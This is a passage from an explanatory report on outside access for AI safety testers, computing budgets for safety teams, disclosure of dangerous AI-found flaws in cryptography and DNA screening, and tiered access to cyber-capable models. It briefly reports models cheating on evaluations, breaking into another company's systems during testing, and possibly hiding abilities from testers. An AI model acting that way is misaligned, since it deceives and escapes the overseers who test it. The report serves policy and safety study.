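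Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, another testing organisation, argues that even generous testing before release comes too late, because a misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests. The week before the Axios article, OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during safety testing.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the nearest thing to a common standard. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers can show they comply with the EU's AI Act by following the code or in some other way. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. The online wiki article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says companies that sign must have independent outsiders evaluate their models, unless they can show that a model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies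 or that they could not find a qualified evaluator.

The code asks for "appropriate" access without defining it, although it does give a figure for time: at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues interpret the minimum as including:

- versions of the model without safeguards, and the model's reasoning
- the system prompt, which is the developer's standing instructions to the model
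- an outline of the dual-use topics in the training data
- substantial detail about the safeguards.

They think companies could already go further and let testers retrain models through a service, but they accept that others may read the code differently. The Commission's enforcement powers, which include demanding access to models, were due to start on August 2, 2026. If a company that signed the code gives a tester five days, the tester can at least point to the 20-day figure.

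### Computing power

When one AI model investigates another, both use computing power. Sheshadri and colleagues compared 13 set-ups on 56 models with 16 runs each, or about 11,600 investigations if every set-up ran on every model. The investigator produced 25,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, in each investigation. That makes about 290 million tokens, not counting the other models' replies. The investigator was a small model with a fairly simple job. Tests of advanced hacking skills involve much longer tasks, and Axios reports that their computing costs are becoming prohibitive.

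Besides computing, testers may have to pay for the test material itself. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that clients want a benchmark built on serious, unpublished software flaws, known as zero-days. He said that building it responsibly would mean buying the flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, a small set of twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million before any testing.

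METR secured funding commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, which will pay for much more than model testing. It takes no payment from companies for its evaluations and risk assessments, but its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it free access and tokens. Smaller groups can use Hawk, the software METR released for running large evaluations in the cloud, but they still have to obtain the computing power.

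Safety researchers inside a company don't have to raise money, but they compete with its products for chips. In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, which was to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people, and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen anonymous sources who say the team never got close to that. Managers routinely refused requests for extra chips, and some of the team's more ambitious ideas stalled. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, said publicly when he resigned in May 2024 that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team, which had about 25 people, and did not respond to Kahn's questions. According to gentic.news's summary of a later New Yorker investigation, people close to the team claimed its real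 share was 1–2%.

The promise was loose enough that OpenAI could have kept it and still given the team very little. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it meant 20% each year, 5% a year, or 1–2% for three years and the rest in the fourth. The promise also referred to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total then doubled every year, 5% of the original amount would be only about 0.6% of the total three years later. A useful promise would give an amount for each quarter, say whether the share grows with the company, and name someone outside the product teams to settle disputes. Publishing the amount used would let outsiders check whether the company was keeping its promise.

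### Research without privileged access

Researchers can do a good deal of safety research without help from a closed model's developer. Taylor's and Sheshadri's teams both worked with open-weight models and released the models they made so that others could repeat or improve on the work. Much of the evidence about whether white-box access helps therefore comes from models that anyone can download. METR has also evaluated models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement.

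Open-weight models are good for inventing and comparing methods, but researchers cannot use them to find out whether a particular closed model is safe or whether its developer's monitoring works. A method that succeeds on Llama 3.3 may fail on a newer, more capable model. Still, it seems reasonable to expect people to get their method working on an open model before they ask for white-box access to a closed one.

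Privileged access can also bias what researchers publish. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about the evaluation. METR says the review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

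The terms of the Frontier Risk Report were better, since the four companies could not veto publication. They could still redact information about themselves, and any participant could leave without the public being told. METR also admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and avoided conspicuous comparisons between companies. Lawrence Chan, a former METR employee, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side".

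METR has still published unwelcome findings. It criticised Anthropic's report, and it found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any public model it had tested in the same way. So the bias is probably towards leaving things out rather than giving false reassurance, and it is hardest to detect when a company withdraws and no report appears.

The other side has a smaller bias, because much of the argument for deeper access comes from people who would use it. Employees of Apollo Research helped write Casper and colleagues' paper, and staff from METR and Apollo helped write *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which calls for "deep, secure access to non-public information". That doesn't make them wrong, but developers can fairly ask them to show what the extra access would reveal.

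### Choosing the least access that answers the question

Showing that a model is dangerous usually takes less access than showing that it is safe. If a tester gets the public version to write a working attack, the danger is established without access to the weights. If the tester fails, the failure has several possible explanations, and each requires different access to check. The safest approach is to start with little access and add only what would rule out the most likely remaining explanation.

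Take a tester who asks for the weights of a closed model to find out whether it can write exploits. The developer should first ask which decision depends on the answer. If the decision is whether to release the model to the public, the tests could proceed like this:

1. The tester tries the version that the public would get. If it writes exploits, the safeguards are inadequate and the test can stop.
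2. If it refuses, the tester tries a version without safeguards and reads its reasoning.
3. If that version also fails, the tester gets more attempts and more time, because a rare success is easy to miss.
4. If the tester suspects that the model is hiding its ability, the developer trains it on a few correct demonstrations supplied by the tester and returns the results.
5. If the results conflict with the company's own, the tester asks for the records of those internal tests.

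The weights stay with the developer throughout. If the developer plans to publish them, the tester should go straight to retraining the model, since anyone who downloads it could do the same. The tester can still do this on the developer's machines.

Granting a tester less access also limits the damage if the tester's own security fails. In 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to reach public models, and later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive. Stricter security reduces this risk but slows researchers down.

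How far people can rely on the company's word also matters. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, and auditors can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. They describe the lowest level as the best that current practice achieves and the top two as not yet feasible. For now, a tester who relied on documents from the company should say so next to the conclusion. Casper and colleagues argue that people need to know what access the auditors had to interpret an audit properly.

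Before the work starts, the tester and the company should agree in writing on the number of days, the usage limits and the right to publish. The company has much less reason to be generous about these terms once the tester has found something embarrassing.

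## Deciding which findings to publish, share privately or withhold

A tester with good access will sooner or later find something that attackers would also like to know. Publishing it may be unwise even if the tester has the right to do so. Shevlane and Dafoe offer a test for such decisions that comes down to whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, whether they could use it, and whether defenders could act on it in time.

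### How the test works

Publishing a finding gives attackers little new knowledge if most of them would discover it themselves or learn it from each other. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. They would set aside the argument, which researchers sometimes make, that another team will soon publish the same thing.

Some findings give attackers everything they need, while others are useless without money and expertise. Even defensive knowledge can help an attacker. Researchers built Grover, an AI model that writes fake news, to study such articles, and they also built a detector. When they discarded the articles the detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect. Anyone with a copy of the detector could do the same, which is a reason not to release it publicly.

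For defenders, it matters whether a flaw has a remedy and how hard that remedy is to deploy. A website's owner can change the code once and protect every visitor. Locks are much harder to fix. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

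Publishing a finding most helps people who are skilled enough to use it but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls within it depends on what the researcher releases. Code helps less skilled attackers, a model's weights help those who cannot afford to train one, and an idea alone helps people who were already close to having it.

A made-up example shows how the three answers combine. Suppose 60 hostile groups could use a finding if someone published it in full, and five of them can discover it on their own. The table shows the danger over two years in group-months. One group-month is one group able to use the finding for one month.

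| Finding | Publish at once | Tell defenders first | Tell nobody |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software flaw (repaired in 1 month under public pressure, 3 months in private) | 60 × 1 = 60 | 5 × 3 = 15 | 5 × 24 = 120 |
| Weak cryptography in wide use (replaced in 12 months or 18) | 60 × 12 = 720 | 5 × 18 = 90 | 5 × 24 = 120 |
| Way to strengthen a pathogen (no countermeasure) | 60 × 24 = 1,440 | 5 × 24 = 120 | 5 × 24 = 120 |

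Software flaws are usually quick to repair, so telling the makers is well worth it. Flaws in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private and proves who sent it, can usually be remedied too, because users can switch to a different algorithm. But both ends of a connection must support the new algorithm, and some devices cannot be updated. In this example, telling more people about a pathogen that has no vaccine or treatment gains nothing and makes a leak more likely. Attacks with pathogens could also do far more harm than most software attacks, so each group-month in the bottom row should count for more.

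The best choice depends heavily on how many groups can find the flaw on their own. If more than 20 of the 60 groups could find the software flaw, publishing at once would be better than telling the maker first. For the cryptographic weakness, the threshold is 40. For the pathogen, publishing is never the better choice. Better AI models strengthen the case for publishing because they let more groups discover flaws, but they also weaken it because they help unskilled groups use what others publish.

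Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively argue that publishing AI research harms security more often than publishing software flaws does, because many misuses of AI exploit social habits instead of code. Criminals have already used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and no software update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. The argument covers only security and leaves out other benefits of open science, such as medical progress, so a finding that would harm security may still be worth publishing.

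### HAWK, an attack published with its code

A digital signature lets a computer check who sent a message or who runs a website. HAWK was a candidate for a new US standard for signatures that even quantum computers could not forge. Its designers include the cryptographer Leo Ducas, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a much better attack on HAWK, which Claude Mythos Preview found after the scheme had survived two years of expert review.

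HAWK's security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's grid could attack the scheme, but they had not established whether the grid contained one that an attacker could find. Mythos found one, which cut the expected work of recovering a secret key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack, but users would have needed keys twice as long for the same security, which removed many of the reasons for choosing HAWK.

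Finding the attack on HAWK took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The researcher guiding the model was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, so anyone with an equally good model could probably have found the attack too. But attackers could not use it, because nobody was using HAWK to protect anything. Defenders only had to stop considering HAWK as a standard.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on July 28, with demonstration code and a notice to the public mailing list for the standards process. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to the website PostQuantum.com. The delay gave them time to check the result, but publishing earlier would have put no users at risk.

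Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green as saying that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at this work, because the world is still moving to new algorithms. A flaw found during the selection process disqualifies a candidate, but if it is found ten years later, every organisation that adopted the algorithm has to replace it.

### The December weaknesses, a warning without the method

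When Anthropic published the HAWK attack, it asked how researchers should react if a model broke cryptography that people depend on. The US government and the leading AI companies had already been discussing a milder version of that problem since the summer, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026).

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement on December 5 (Anthropic, 2026) that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had first reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics.

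The public had learned of the problem three days earlier. On December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects US government communications and breaks foreign codes, urged the operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, lists its advice:

- make an inventory of the algorithms in use
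- modernise the systems that manage keys
- decide what to do with equipment that cannot be updated
- move web connections to a current protocol with approved settings.

None of these steps requires knowing how the attack works. This is the main difference from a software flaw, which a programmer can hardly repair without knowing where it is. Weak cryptography is fixed by replacing it, so the companies could keep the attack method secret and still tell defenders most of what they needed to know. Knowing which algorithms are weak would still have helped an organisation with a hundred systems decide which to fix first.

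How long the method must stay secret depends on how quickly systems move to new algorithms. An executive order earlier in the year had already brought the federal deadline forward from 2035 to 2030. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. If the method leaks that summer, they will be ready but many others won't. If the weaknesses affect encryption as well as signatures, replacing the algorithms cannot protect messages that a spy agency has already intercepted and stored.

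The secret may not last until 2030. Two companies made such discoveries separately within a few months, and VandeHei reports that Google had also made progress, though less. This suggests that other well-equipped laboratories could make them too. Using the attacks may be harder than discovering them. According to VandeHei, the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. If the attacks are harder to use, the main threat for now comes from states, against which secrecy is least effective.

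### The reported request for a pause

Pausing research goes further than withholding its findings. The New York Times, relying on unnamed sources, reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei also reports that the administration asked for a pause, but says it is unclear whether all the companies agreed. The NSA has since disputed these reports (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

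Faisal also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff in mid-November to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems whose solutions could break cryptography. Chen reportedly warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet".

The case for a pause is mostly about theft. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the work and use it to make its own progress. If a pause prevents a discovery, nobody can steal it. AI companies are responsible for their own security.

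Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, opposes slowing discovery but supports careful disclosure, especially when people need time to assess a discovery and respond to it (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). Cryptography is strong largely because researchers have spent decades openly trying to break it, and no one can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a handful of laboratories. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the subject, which the article discloses, because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

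Goldwasser's argument is convincing for the first discoveries, which were worth making because without them the NSA would have had no new weakness to warn about. It is less convincing for further attacks on the same old algorithms. Defenders already know they must replace these algorithms, so they would learn little from another attack, while anyone who stole it would gain a lot. A short pause in research on such attacks could be sensible if rivals are not about to catch up.

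Research on the replacement standards is different, because everyone is about to depend on them. On November 30, Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of them. Goldwasser writes that using it against today's systems would take quantum computing resources of "astronomical proportions". Attackers therefore can't use it yet, and engineers still have time to choose larger keys or different mathematics. A pause that covered this work would delay the discovery of any serious flaw until the new standards were in use worldwide.

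### Biology and tiered access to data

Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen orders for sequences from dangerous organisms. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Science, October 2025), Bruce Wittmann and colleagues tested that software by redesigning proteins of concern with openly available AI tools, working only on computers. The software could not reliably recognise the redesigned versions. The researchers told the software's makers and users, helped develop patches, and published only afterwards. The patched tools caught about 97% of the versions most likely to still function.

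A software researcher would have handled it the same way, which was possible because the flaw was in software. The patch does nothing about the proteins themselves, and it can't help if a supplier doesn't screen its orders. It also lacks the many later layers of defence that a computer network has. If someone places 50 such orders and each independently has a 3% chance of getting past screening, the chance that at least one does is 78%. In practice, a supplier would probably become suspicious long before the fiftieth order.

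The redesigned sequences have the same problem as Grover's detector. Developers of screening software need them to test their products, but the sequences would be just as useful to someone trying to get past the screening. Wittmann and colleagues therefore published the general finding and put the sensitive data and code under tiered access. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit, checks who applicants are and why they want the material, and the conditions are stricter for more hazardous material.

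Tiered access lets some outsiders check the work, which complete secrecy would prevent. But someone has to judge applications for as long as the data remain dangerous, and nobody can take back a copy from an approved applicant who turns out to be dishonest.

Jassi Pannu, Doni Bloomfield and other biosecurity researchers have proposed grading biological data by "biosecurity data levels", modelled on the safety levels of laboratories. Most data would stay open. Restrictions would apply to the small part that could teach an AI model to predict or design dangerous properties of pathogens. This is better than restricting whole fields of biology, because vaccine designers also need large amounts of data about viruses. But the data has to be graded before publication, when it may be hard to judge what a future model could learn from it.

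### Keeping information out of the model

A developer can also withhold information from an AI model by removing it from the model's training text. This is most useful for open-weight models, because users can undo a model's training to refuse requests but cannot so easily extract information it was never trained on.

O'Brien and colleagues (2025) tested this with biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on filtered text. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by today's standards. The filter first flagged documents containing suspicious terms, then used a small AI model to decide which of those to remove. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

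The researchers then retrained the models on text related to biological threats, as an attacker might. The filtered models substantially resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, while safeguards that developers add after the main training have generally not lasted more than a few dozen steps. Filtering did not visibly damage unrelated abilities.

However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when a user or a search tool supplied it. The method therefore works best against novices who don't know what to look for. An expert who already has the right documents can paste them in without retraining the model. The experiment also measured knowledge as a proxy for danger, and a model that fails such questions might still help with other parts of an attack.

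Hacking ability seems harder to remove. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the Chinese company Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the training data for its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, which doubled its failure rate. But its predecessor had scored only 33%, so attackers gained much more from the model's general improvement than they lost to the filtering.

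A likely reason is that hacking relies heavily on ordinary programming. A model that can work out why a large program crashes has much of the skill needed to find security flaws, and a developer cannot remove that skill without ruining the product. Dangerous biology may depend more on specialised facts, which are easier to filter out. The two results are not directly comparable, though, because one measures knowledge in small models and the other measures performance in a large one.

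Filtering also makes the model worse at hacking for defenders, such as a hospital that runs Kimi K3.1 Pro to check its own systems, while a criminal with some skill can retrain the model on attack material. Filtering an open-weight model therefore does little for cybersecurity and may hurt honest users more than attackers. It looks much more worthwhile for biology, since few people need a general-purpose chatbot that can explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, and those who do can apply for a specialised model.

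### What secrecy costs defenders

The usual objection to secrecy is that attackers may already know about a flaw, so withholding it only keeps its victims ignorant. The December warnings partly support this objection. Officials had known for months, while organisations without inside information went on buying and installing systems. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) says the warnings were so confusing that even security experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was. Anthropic had published research on the new standards two days before the NSA warned about other, secret discoveries, and the NSA did not say whether the two were connected. Faisal reports online rumours that Anthropic had broken a major cipher such as RSA, which helps to protect online banking. The price of bitcoin fell sharply that week.

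The NSA could have avoided much of that confusion, without revealing the method, by saying on the first day that its warning had nothing to do with Anthropic's papers. Instead, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre made this clear the next day, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026).

Broad limits on what models may do can harm defenders in a similar way. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that dozens of security leaders warned in June that the US government's measures against Anthropic could weaken American cyber defences. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, said the measures set a precedent that American models "can't do defensive security research". Anthropic and OpenAI are now adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop attacks on widely used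 cryptography. Unless the companies make exceptions, these safeguards will also hinder academics who look for weaknesses in order to report them.

#### Errors that nobody outside can catch

Secret findings can also be wrong. In July, alongside its HAWK finding, Anthropic published a faster attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Mythos found the attack in about a week. Two Anthropic researchers who were not cryptography experts then spent nearly a month gaining confidence that it was correct. If the company had kept the result secret, few other people could have helped check it.

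Matthew Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) why the attack on HAWK was easier to verify. The attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code can watch it recover keys. A computer can check a formal proof of an attack like the one on AES, but a human expert often still has to confirm that it proves the right statement.

A company can convince sceptics that a working attack is real without publishing it. An outside cryptographer creates a key and gives the company only the public half. If the company sends back the secret half, the cryptographer knows that the attack works but not how. If the attack exists only on paper, or needs more computing power than anyone has yet used on it, the company has to show the method to a few outside experts under a confidentiality agreement. For the December weaknesses, the British agency's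 chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. That is reassuring, but the agency learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and academics still cannot examine the result.

#### Who decides when the secret ends

The NSA's two roles give outsiders another reason to worry, because an agency that breaks foreign codes could benefit if other countries were slow to replace weak codes. In this case, however, VandeHei reports that the NSA issued its public warning sooner than even the companies expected. Still, future secrets should not depend on the agency choosing to warn people.

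Coordinated disclosure deals with a similar problem in software by setting a deadline, so that a maker cannot put off dealing with a flaw indefinitely. A ninety-day deadline would be far too short for cryptography that takes years to replace. The finder and the government could instead agree on a date to review whether the finding should stay secret, and on events that would end the secrecy early, such as a leak or another team's publication. Anthropic and OpenAI have not announced such a date.

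### Three findings put to the test

The 27-year-old flaw that Anthropic's model found in OpenBSD can serve as an example from software, the December weaknesses as one from cryptography, and the redesigned protein sequences as one from biology.

| Finding | Would attackers find it anyway? | Could they use it? | Could defenders act in time? | Sensible choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenBSD flaw | Probably, once they have a similar model | Yes, on unrepaired machines | Yes, after the makers write a fix | Tell the makers, then publish |
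| December weaknesses | Strong states might | Perhaps, with enough computing power | Only over months or years | Publish the warning and the remedy, and withhold the method for now |
| Redesigned sequences | Some could, since the design tools are open | Only with laboratory skill and a supplier | Partly, by improving the screening | Publish the general finding, and vet people who want the sequences |

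New facts could change each of these choices. If OpenBSD's developers had ignored the report, the finder would have had good reason to publish after 90 days, because users could at least have switched off the affected feature.

If the method behind the December weaknesses leaked to criminals, continued secrecy would mostly protect the criminals. The companies should then name the affected algorithms at once, even though few organisations would be ready. Naming them sooner would also be reasonable if people now replacing their systems turn out to be replacing the wrong ones first.

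The biological case would change most if the finding concerned a pathogen instead of the software that screens for it. Suppose a researcher discovered a change that made a virus more dangerous, few others were likely to discover it, and no vaccine was expected. Sharing the details with all vetted readers would then reach too many people. The researcher should tell only the few people who could work on a countermeasure, and if no one could, leave the details unpublished.

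## Choosing who is admitted and on what terms

A company that shares a model or a finding only with vetted people can err by admitting someone who will misuse the access or by turning away someone who would have used it well. A stricter check usually makes the first mistake less likely and the second more likely, so the company needs some idea of how much harm each would do.

### Promote, manage or deny

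The IAPS proposal for differential access describes three approaches, which get stricter as capabilities get riskier. Developers *promote* a capability by publishing it, or by giving defenders early access and money to adopt it. They *manage* access by checking who the users are and controlling what each can do. They *deny access by default* to the riskiest capabilities, such as one that would let an ordinary user carry out state-level attacks.

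The choice depends mainly on the model's capability. The developer tests what the model can do in attack and defence, then estimates what others could add by retraining it or building tools around it. The developer also checks whether open-weight models can already do the same things, so a model that is suitable for only a few defenders at first may be suitable for everybody a year later.

According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), OpenAI gave vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber in August 2026. The model reached the "High" level of hacking ability on OpenAI's scale. OpenAI delayed a stronger model, Astra, after it reached critical hacking abilities in safety testing.

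Defenders differ too, both in how much depends on them and in how safely they could handle a powerful tool. IAPS describes three types:

- Keystone defenders are important and well equipped, and their products or services protect many other organisations.
- Low-maturity critical actors, such as many hospitals and water utilities, run something people depend on but lack the staff or money to secure it well.
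- Lower-criticality force multipliers, such as independent researchers, run nothing vital themselves but find flaws or build tools that help others.

Ee and Kraprayoon point out in *Beyond Glasswing* (2026) that Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation are keystone defenders and were among the first partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing.

Defenders normally need more mature security to get access to more capable models. This suits a company like Apple but leaves out hospitals, which need help most and are least able to keep a dangerous tool safe. For the riskiest models, IAPS suggests that a government or another trusted operator keep the model to itself, attack a hospital's systems with permission, and report what it finds. The hospital then doesn't need access to the model, though it still needs someone to make the repairs.

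Ee and Kraprayoon, who worked on the IAPS proposal, accept that managing access delays useful products, divides organisations into those with access and those without, and makes a developer's claims about its own model harder to verify. If a developer overestimates how dangerous its model is, it will restrict the model too tightly, and few outsiders will be able to notice.

### The programmes of 2026

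Anthropic initially denied access to almost everyone, inviting about 50 organisations into Project Glasswing in April. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners, including Microsoft, Google and the bank JPMorganChase. Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in usage credits.

In June, about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries joined, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Many came from industries mostly missing from the first group, such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic chose organisations whose software would cause a catastrophe if attackers broke into it, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project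 Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

The partners found many flaws, but Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. At 150 new members every two months, admitting the first 100,000 would take more than a century.

On October 6, Anthropic merged Glasswing with an older program for vetted security teams. The combined program has three tiers, and anyone who meets a tier's conditions can apply (Anthropic, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026).

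OpenAI began with broader admission to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which opened in February with an automated identity check, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The company later added higher, narrower levels for people willing to do more to prove that they were defenders.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows what each access level unlocked in May, using a published flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. When asked for a working exploit, ordinary GPT-5.5 refused and offered safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions. The version for verified defenders wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on, but refused to run it against a live web address. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which went to a smaller group, also wrote a program to attack the live address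 and tried it on a test server. OpenAI had trained this model mainly to refuse fewer requests rather than to be better at hacking.

A security tester and a criminal could make that last request in the same words, and the model cannot tell from a system's address whether the user has permission to attack it. Vetting the user partly makes up for this, but checking the permission itself works better, so Anthropic requires in-house and government teams in its middle tier to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. In November, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber as a model trained to stay within the limits that researchers set. That should prevent accidents by honest users, but a dishonest user can set limits that include systems they have no permission to attack.

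OpenAI's programme now has two tiers under the name Daybreak. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* recommends Daybreak Blue as the starting point for most defenders and describes Daybreak Red as offering models trained specially for security work.

| Tier | Who can get it | What it adds | Main checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations, with no default limit on users | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming that a flaw is real | Photo ID for individuals, business registration for organisations, two-step login |
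| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Also evidence of experience, background checks, company-controlled devices |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Tests of critical systems such as power grids | Also a joint review with the US government |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Approved adults and organisations | General models for finding flaws, analysing malware and checking fixes | Identity check, account security, limits on approved use |
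| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Approved individuals and organisations | Security models for validating exploits and testing systems | The same kinds of check |

For Red Team Access, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) requires a small testing firm without an accreditation or similar proof to have a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognised certificates, public information about its services, and a recent report, contract or client reference. OpenAI's description of its criteria is less specific, saying that it considers identity, risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly.

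#### How much each tier unlocks

Admission to a lower tier, Daybreak Blue, gives users little more help with advanced work, such as linking several exploits into one attack, than the public model does. Axios reports that in OpenAI's tests, Daybreak Blue responded to 2% of requests for such work and the public GPT-5.6 Sol to 1.5%, while Daybreak Red responded to 95%.

*Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic got a similar result when it gave Claude Opus 5.5 five attempts at each of ten multi-stage hacking challenges. The public version's safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, the safeguards blocked 46 attempts at some point, and the other four succeeded.

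So a dishonest user in a lower tier gets little help with a complete attack. Such a user could still get help with the steps that the tier allows, such as confirming that a flaw is real, and do the rest with an open-weight model. The tests do not measure that combination.

#### Monitoring and removal

Both companies monitor users after admitting them. Anthropic normally requires users to let it store their data, and its staff review automated warnings of misuse. But organisations that already have an exemption from data storage can keep it when they use the programme for their own internal work. A bank has good reason to keep details of its unrepaired flaws off another company's servers, but misuse at that bank would be harder to detect. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems that they control. SecurityBrief Asia lists monitoring among the controls on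 both Daybreak tiers.

Anthropic vets organisations but relies on them to check their own staff. If each of the roughly 200 Glasswing organisations had 25 users in the top tier, about 5,000 people would have access to the least restricted version of the model.

Anthropic can, at its sole discretion, narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. An organisation that exceeds its user limit in the top two tiers can lose access in every workspace until it is back within the limit. Applicants who fail can keep using the public models and can reapply after seven days.

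Access can also end by accident. An error at OpenAI forced some Daybreak Blue users to verify themselves again, and the company warned that reapplying did not guarantee they would regain access. A defender who loses access during an attack can't wait for a decision on a new application. It would be better to restore access temporarily, with close monitoring, while someone examines the case.

### The US government's part

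In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic described the order as an export control directive "to suspend all access" to them. A company that has never checked its users' nationality can hardly obey such an order without blocking everyone. A company that has checked would still have to cut off some members of security teams, which often include people from several countries.

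Later that month, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 Sol to a small vetted group at the government's request. The administration also issued an executive order on vetting, and by September it had a "trusted partner" programme that gives members the most advanced models before the public gets them. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reported that people outside the administration were confused about the programme, and that membership may be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America".

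A company that doesn't know the criteria can't prepare to meet them. If the government turns it down, the company can't tell whether it lacks a document or political favour. Anthropic's list of acceptable evidence is much better in this respect, though some honest applicants will struggle to provide it.

As of early December, the arrangements are more settled than in June. Anthropic offers newer versions of both suspended models, Fable to the public with safeguards and Mythos to members of all three tiers. It reviews every application for Specialized Access, the top tier, together with the US government, but doesn't mention government reviews for the lower two. Glasswing members move into the top tier without new approval for the models they already use. OpenAI itself reviews requests for Daybreak. From December 15, Anthropic will require Defense Access users to have phishing-resistant logins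 and will ban API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach a model, because a thief can use a stolen key from anywhere.

Joint review makes sense for the top tier. A government may know that an innocent-looking firm works for a foreign intelligence service, while the AI company can see how its customers use the model. For a small business that wants to analyse malware, the same review would add delay and probably prevent little harm. Joint review also gives one government influence over other countries' defences. A power company in Brazil has to go through an American review before it can use Specialized Access to test its grid. Anthropic says it is working with the US government to make more organisations eligible, including abroad.

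### Which mistake costs more

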